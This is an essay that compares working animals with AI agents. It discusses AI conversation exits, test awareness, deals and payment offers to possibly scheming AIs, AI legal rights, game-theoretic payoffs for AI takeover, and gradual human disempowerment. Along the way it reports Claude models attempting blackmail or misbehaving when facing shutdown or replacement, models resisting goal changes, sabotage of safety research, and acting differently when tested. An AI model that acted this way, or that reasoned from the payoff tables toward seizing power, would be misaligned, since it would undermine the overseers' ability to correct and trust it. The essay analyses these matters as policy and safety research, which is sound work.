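When real targets are rare, dog handlers plant some, and AI developers can similarly mix in tasks whose correct answers they already know. Like the planted targets, these tasks have to resemble the real ones closely enough that the agent treats them alike.

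### What does a refusal tell the handler?

When a guide dog won't step off the kerb, its handler should check for a car before repeating the order. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a way to stop too, by letting them end some conversations in its chat app. Claude could do this if the user asked, or as a last resort when a user kept making harmful or abusive demands after Claude had tried to redirect them. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. After Claude ended a chat, the user could start a new one straight away. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Claude had any welfare to protect, and described the option as an easy precaution in case it did.

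Ensign, Sleight and Fish studied such exits more widely in *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025). They had a range of models continue real conversations and let them leave in three ways: by using a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to go. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. A horse's answers about its blanket would presumably vary less with how it was asked. After allowing for false positives and for differences between the models that wrote the original conversations, the researchers estimated that the real-world rate is likely between 0.06% and 7%.

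On one set of their test situations, how often a model refused did not predict how often it left. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, tended to make models refuse less but leave more. A dog that no longer growls may still walk away, and a model that someone has talked out of refusing may still leave. Giving a model a way out may therefore reveal something even after it has stopped refusing.

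But a model's exit is harder to interpret than a horse's choice of board, because the horses had felt what each choice led to. A model that ends a chat usually has no later experience of having left, so it can't discover that leaving was a relief or a mistake. Its tendency to leave comes from training, and the developer may have put it there on purpose. An exit is therefore good evidence that something in the conversation resembles what the model was trained to avoid, but weak evidence of distress.

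Anthropic has since made the option available in Claude Code, its programming agent. The constitution it published in January 2026 also lets Claude decline work openly, as a conscientious objector would, but doesn't let it deliberately do a poor job while pretending to do its best. This is the right rule to borrow from guide dogs, whose handlers need a definite stop rather than vague reluctance. An open refusal takes some of the user's time, but an unannounced exception like the one in Lundqvist's documents can spoil a whole experiment before anyone finds it.

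An AI agent can also explain a refusal in words, which a dog can't. The explanation may be useful, but Claude was guessing when it explained why it added the exception. The lesson about refusals therefore carries over in part. A handler should make it easy for the agent to refuse openly and should look for a problem when it does, but shouldn't assume the agent's explanation is correct.

### Does familiarity survive the next version?

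Wood bases the case for familiarity on pet owners, who may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though they know less about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank crews also sense when something is wrong with their machines. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust from familiarity doesn't automatically make an owner good at predicting a pet, and that some technical knowledge is needed too. Wood also wants future handlers to help train an AI system from the beginning and to try to trick or break it, so that they learn where it fails.

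Airport security staff work in two ways with partners whose inner workings they can't see. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025) note in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* that dog handlers often work only with particular dogs, whereas X-ray operators usually rotate between machines and rely on general expectations of the technology. An AI agent resembles the X-ray machine in that thousands of people can use copies of the same model, so what one person learns about it can help all the others. A handler who knows one Labrador well has learned only a limited amount about another.

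But identical copies don't always behave alike. The same Claude model misbehaved more under another name, so someone who knows it as a polite assistant may not know how it will act when a company gives it a different name, instructions and tools. Wood's warning about networks also applies, because a fault that one handler overlooks is present in every copy.

New versions are a bigger problem. A mahout can work with the same elephant for twenty years, but a developer can replace a model within months, and the new one may go wrong in different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have similar names but behaved quite differently in situations far from their training. If the new model also writes down less of its reasoning, a handler who had learned to spot trouble in the old model's notes has to learn to spot it some other way.

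Handlers also need the agent to behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. In research that Anthropic published in May 2026, as reported by the blog monkfrom.earth, Claude believed it was being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Its written reasoning rarely showed this. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves better during it, but it gives a handler reason to worry. Anthropic has tried to get round the problem by altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of tests, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this work as its motivating example.

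Familiarity therefore carries over poorly to general-purpose agents that their developers keep replacing. It should carry over better to a system that stays the same for years and has a regular crew, which is closer to the military teams Wood has in mind. People who use an agent every day may know its ordinary behaviour better than its testers do, since the agent rarely mistakes real work for a test. But ordinary work seldom includes the situations that matter most. A shepherd sees ewes bolt often enough to learn how a dog will respond, whereas few people will ever see what their AI agent does when it has information that an engineer is about to shut it down, a situation in which older Claude models sometimes tried blackmail.

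## What changes when the other party is the more capable one?

In almost every partnership between people and animals, the people plan further ahead. A falconer decides how much the bird eats, whether it flies that day and whether it breeds, and can track it by radio if it leaves. The bird is faster and sees better, but it can't predict what the falconer will do next month. Someone working with an AI agent that plans better than any person may be in the bird's position, and the agent may eventually no longer need that person's help.

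### What people would still hold

Paying an agent is the simplest of the four ways to make staying worthwhile for it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that an AI needs computing power for almost any goal and that people currently own all the computers. People could therefore offer it computing time, electricity or money for as long as they control these resources.

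It would be harder to make leaving a worse option for an AI. An escaped AI would need computers to run on, so companies could secure theirs and refuse to rent to it, but it would need only one careless or willing owner.

People could also make leaving worse for the AI by threatening to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think even an unreliable off switch would help, because a rebellious AI would have to consider that it might work. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people. But companies also retire well-behaved models whenever better ones come along. An AI that expects to be replaced however it behaves has less to gain from staying, so the power to switch it off can weaken the participation condition as well as strengthen it.

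People have the greatest advantage in changing what the AI wants, because they train it before it is capable enough to stop them, much as a breeder chooses a puppy's parents. But training is unreliable, and correcting a mistake later may be difficult. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans often hear that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes and chasing insects off crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay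 for it. An AI can talk to people, so that obstacle wouldn't apply.

Trade needs very little communication, as honeyguides and honey-hunters show. Perhaps ants aren't flexible enough to learn even what a whistle means, in which case their limited ability, and not just the lack of a shared language, keeps people from trading with them. A very advanced AI might likewise find that explaining a job to a person takes longer than doing it.

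Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people can. Grace still expects people to keep some niche uses for a while.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Being worse at every task doesn't rule out trade. Suppose an AI can spend a day producing designs or repairing its computers, and so can a person:

| | Designs in a day | Repairs in a day | Designs given up for each repair |
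|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI needs ten repairs a day. If it does them itself, it has time for only 900 designs. If it gives the person 5 designs to do them, it keeps 995, and the person gets 5 designs instead of 1. Both gain as long as the person receives more than 1 design and fewer than 100. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs, because the person gives up fewer designs for each repair.

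An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of chips or energy instead. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, so an AI short of it might do better to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark."

In the example, the AI would trade at most 100 designs for a day of the person's repairs. Suppose the land and energy needed to keep the person alive would let the AI produce another 20 designs. The person is still worth keeping, because 20 is less than 100. Now suppose better robots let the AI make 1,000 repairs a day. It then gives up only one design for each repair it makes, so it would trade at most 10 designs for the person's work. The person still has the comparative advantage in repairs, but 10 designs is less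 than the 20 the AI could produce with the land and energy the person needs.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as an AI improves, because its time on other work is worth more. That is true, but the person's upkeep can rise at the same rate. If the AI became ten times better at designing and no better at repairs, it would trade up to 1,000 designs for the day's repairs. But the land and energy the person uses would also yield ten times as many designs, so the person's upkeep would rise from 20 designs to 200. The repairs would be worth no more relative to upkeep than before, so the person would be no safer, and any improvement in the AI's repairs would make the person less safe.

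Salib and Goldstein compare people to the cleaner fish that swim safely into a predator's mouth to eat its parasites. The predator spares the fish because the parasites come back and it will need cleaning again. The comparison is encouraging only if people can also offer something that the more capable party will keep needing.

### The horse's wage

Working horses are the standard example of a partner whose upkeep came to cost more than its work was worth. The economist Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He remarks that there was always some wage at which these horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

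When tractors could do the same work for less, horses were still as strong and willing as before. Good treatment and a reliable supply of oats had kept them working for centuries, but neither gave their owners a reason to keep them.

The comparison leaves out that people, unlike horses, start out owning the land, the power stations and the computers. Someone whose work is worth nothing can therefore live on rent, but that protection depends on a more capable AI having reason to respect people's property.

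### Cats and dogs

Some less capable partners have done very well. Dogs live with people, who plan far better than they do, and get food, shelter and sometimes surgery. Cats are a more surprising success because many do no work. People still feed them even though they can be expensive, destructive and difficult at the vet.

Cats and dogs offer little comfort as examples because they were chosen from the species that have done well with people. People have dealt with thousands of others, including the passenger pigeon and the dodo, which are extinct. Even cats and dogs have little say in what happens to them. Owners and vets can agree to neuter a cat, and the cat can't join the discussion. People might face a similar disadvantage if AI systems were much better at coordinating with each other than with people. Switching to another AI, as a dissatisfied parrotfish switches to another cleaner,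 helps less if the AIs have agreed on the terms.

Pets also do well because people like them, which has little to do with trade. Many horses today are kept because their owners enjoy riding. If people became useless to an AI, how it treated them would likewise depend on what it valued, which brings the problem back to how the AI is trained.

### Would legal rights keep the peace?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Companies already have these rights, and nobody thinks companies are conscious. Under present law, an AI can't enforce an agreement or keep what it earns, and its owner may delete it. Salib and Goldstein fear that this leaves both sides with a reason to strike first. They illustrate the danger with invented payoffs:

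| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won. A law against deleting AIs wouldn't help much either, in their view. People would get nothing in return for that protection, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it once it became expensive.

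Ordinary contracts are different because both sides gain from them and courts can enforce them one at a time. In the model, each exchange of, say, computing time for a vaccine gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than the 5,000 units it could have got by attacking. Much the same comparison determines whether a cleaner fish should cheat a client by biting it.

The result depends a lot on how long trade will last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that adding it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange has some chance of being the last, the expected total gain from trade is limited. With a chance of 0.1%, each side can expect 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000 units in total, so attacking for 5,000 is better. Trade is better only if the chance is below 0.06%. The chance might easily be that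 low with billions of small exchanges, but not if the AI expects people to have nothing to sell in a few years. The model also assumes that an AI gains nothing more after a successful attack, but it might then do people's jobs itself.

Even with the favourable numbers, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think granting rights would help by signalling that people mean to cooperate.

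There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among people. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. These results are relevant, but in neither case could one side do everything the other could at a fraction of the cost.

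Rights would also give AIs something the law could take away. A fine can't deter an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted, but it might deter one with savings. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

An AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to stop cooperating. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly powerful ones, which nobody can restrain. For those in between, they think conflict is practically certain without rights, so the worst that rights could do is delay it and make it more destructive. That reply relies too much on their model. If training made most such AIs reasonably cooperative without pay, conflict would be far from certain,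 and giving them wealth could create a danger that wasn't there. The case for rights is much stronger for an AI that people already know is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend.

### Making an offer to an AI

Researchers have also proposed deals that wouldn't require new legal rights. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. It suggests paying them to help prevent takeovers by more dangerous AIs later. Buck (2025) says in *Linkpost*, a short summary of the proposal, that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, whereas a weaker one might have no better option.

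*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists what an AI could offer people in a trade. It could hand over evidence that it had sabotaged safety research, do useful work, or refrain from seizing power. Evidence is the most promising because people can check it immediately. A commitment never to seize power is the least promising because people might not find out it was false until it was too late.

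Paying an AI for confessions could backfire, as rewarding a search dog for every alert does. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* imagines an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI might decide to scheme, avoid getting caught and keep the evidence so it can collect the money.

It isn't clear what AIs would accept as payment. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. A real way to object may have been enough, or the model may have been following its training to be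 honest when invited to be.

Some AIs might be satisfied with very little, and the *Taxonomy* points out that it may then be wrong to make them work for what they want. Falconers face a similar objection when they withhold food from a captive bird.

### Promises and why an AI might doubt them

Unlike an animal's handler, a company can tell an AI exactly what it will get next year, and on what conditions. Such promises make much larger deals possible, but they also require the AI to judge whether the company is telling the truth.

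An AI has good reason to be suspicious of an offer of payment for a confession. Researchers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, and such an offer looks just like one of these tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that developers choose what an AI learns about the world, and that no law stops anyone from defrauding it.

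A rough calculation shows how much doubt costs. Suppose seizing power would be worth 100 units to an AI, and that it gets nothing if it tries and fails or if people break their promise. If it has a chance t of succeeding and believes the promise with probability c, the payment has to be at least

100 × t / c

| Chance of seizing power | Payment if it trusts the offer 90% | Payment if it trusts the offer 50% |
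|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 20 |
| 40% | 44 | 80 |
| 80% | 89 | 160 |

The last figure is more than people have to offer. On these assumptions, a deal is possible only if the AI's trust in people is at least as high as its chance of defeating them.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making such deals cheaper by training AIs to prefer modest, certain payments to large, risky ones. A risk-averse AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If an AI valued a payment by its square root, the deal that costs 20 units in the table would cost only 4. But no amount of risk aversion would make the deal that costs 160 work, because that AI thinks the promise is less likely to pay off than rebellion.

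Trust therefore matters more as the AI becomes more capable. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, analyst Lukas Finnveden argues that people should be able to make credible promises to AIs, and he has proposed that companies adopt formal honesty policies. Forethought's draft policy would reserve a special marker for statements that the company guarantees to be true. Filters would keep users from typing the marker, and an officer would review every use of it each quarter. The company would also avoid making fake offers of cooperation to models that didn't know about the policy. Researchers would have to give up some useful tests under the policy, and an AI might still suspect that the company had faked the policy itself. Forethought therefore suggests adopting it early, to build a long public record that would be hard to fake.

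Finnveden also suggests promising to compensate any AI that gives something up to help people. *Being honest with AIs* says the payment would need a cap, because a company couldn't hand over most of the world to an AI that gave up an 80% chance of ruling it. One reader replied that when the stakes are high enough, good faith isn't enough and "you need a contract with real bite to it." A company could put the money in an independent foundation, so that the AI would have to trust the foundation instead of the company, but the company still couldn't guarantee that a future government would allow the payment.

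In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic said it would keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, without promising to act on them. One reason was safety, because Claude models facing replacement in tests with fictional scenarios had sometimes misbehaved to avoid it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and gave it a newsletter because it had asked for somewhere to share its reflections.

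Anthropic asked for nothing in return for these, so they aren't deals, and a newsletter takes little to produce. Their value is more like that of the wax Yao hunters leave for honeyguides. Later models may learn from their training data that a company kept its word when it could easily have broken it, and they could learn about broken promises in the same way.

### Would the AI keep its side?

People also have to trust the AI. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that human promise-keeping depends on a sense of honour that evolution happened to produce, and that AI training is unlikely to reproduce it. Even with that sense of honour, people don't always keep promises to strangers.

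Supporters of contracts can reply that contracts don't rely on honour, because a supplier delivers to get the next order and to avoid being sued. But this works with an AI only while it wants the next order and the courts can punish it, and a much more capable AI might not need the order or fall within the courts' power. Short deals avoid some of the problem because each side can check what it got before going on, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with them.

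It is also hard to say who is making the promise, because thousands of copies of a model may be running at once. Transformer notes that a deal made in one conversation may not bind the copies in others. In a comment on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Stephen Fowler doubts that people could bargain successfully with systems known to be excellent at manipulation, and worries that individual researchers might start negotiating on their own. A researcher who makes a poor bargain could give a dangerous AI exactly what it needs, whereas a falconer would only lose a bird. This is a good reason to decide in advance who may make offers and what they may offer.

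### When nobody leaves

People could also lose their influence without any AI rebelling or breaking a promise. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and governments depend on their taxes. If AI does the work, companies and governments have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content.

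A worker can lose nearly all their bargaining power while remaining just as free to leave. Suppose a worker's strike costs a firm $1,000 a day. The firm will pay a good deal to prevent it. If an AI can fill in for $20 a day more than the worker's wage, the strike costs the firm only $20 a day, and the firm has little reason to offer the worker more.

Kulveit and colleagues think refusing to use AI wouldn't help much, because firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. People would also have less reason to spend years learning skills that a machine might soon make worthless, which would speed up their replacement. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. This could be hard to recognise as a loss, since the economy would be booming by the usual measures. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and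 energy until some people can't afford basic necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Societies might well interrupt that progress. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and they could tax AI companies or take shares in them long before becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their growing wealth to influence those votes, and a government funded by taxes on AI has less to fear from its citizens. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, voters can see their replacement coming and decide who will own it, but they would need to do so while governments still depended on their work.
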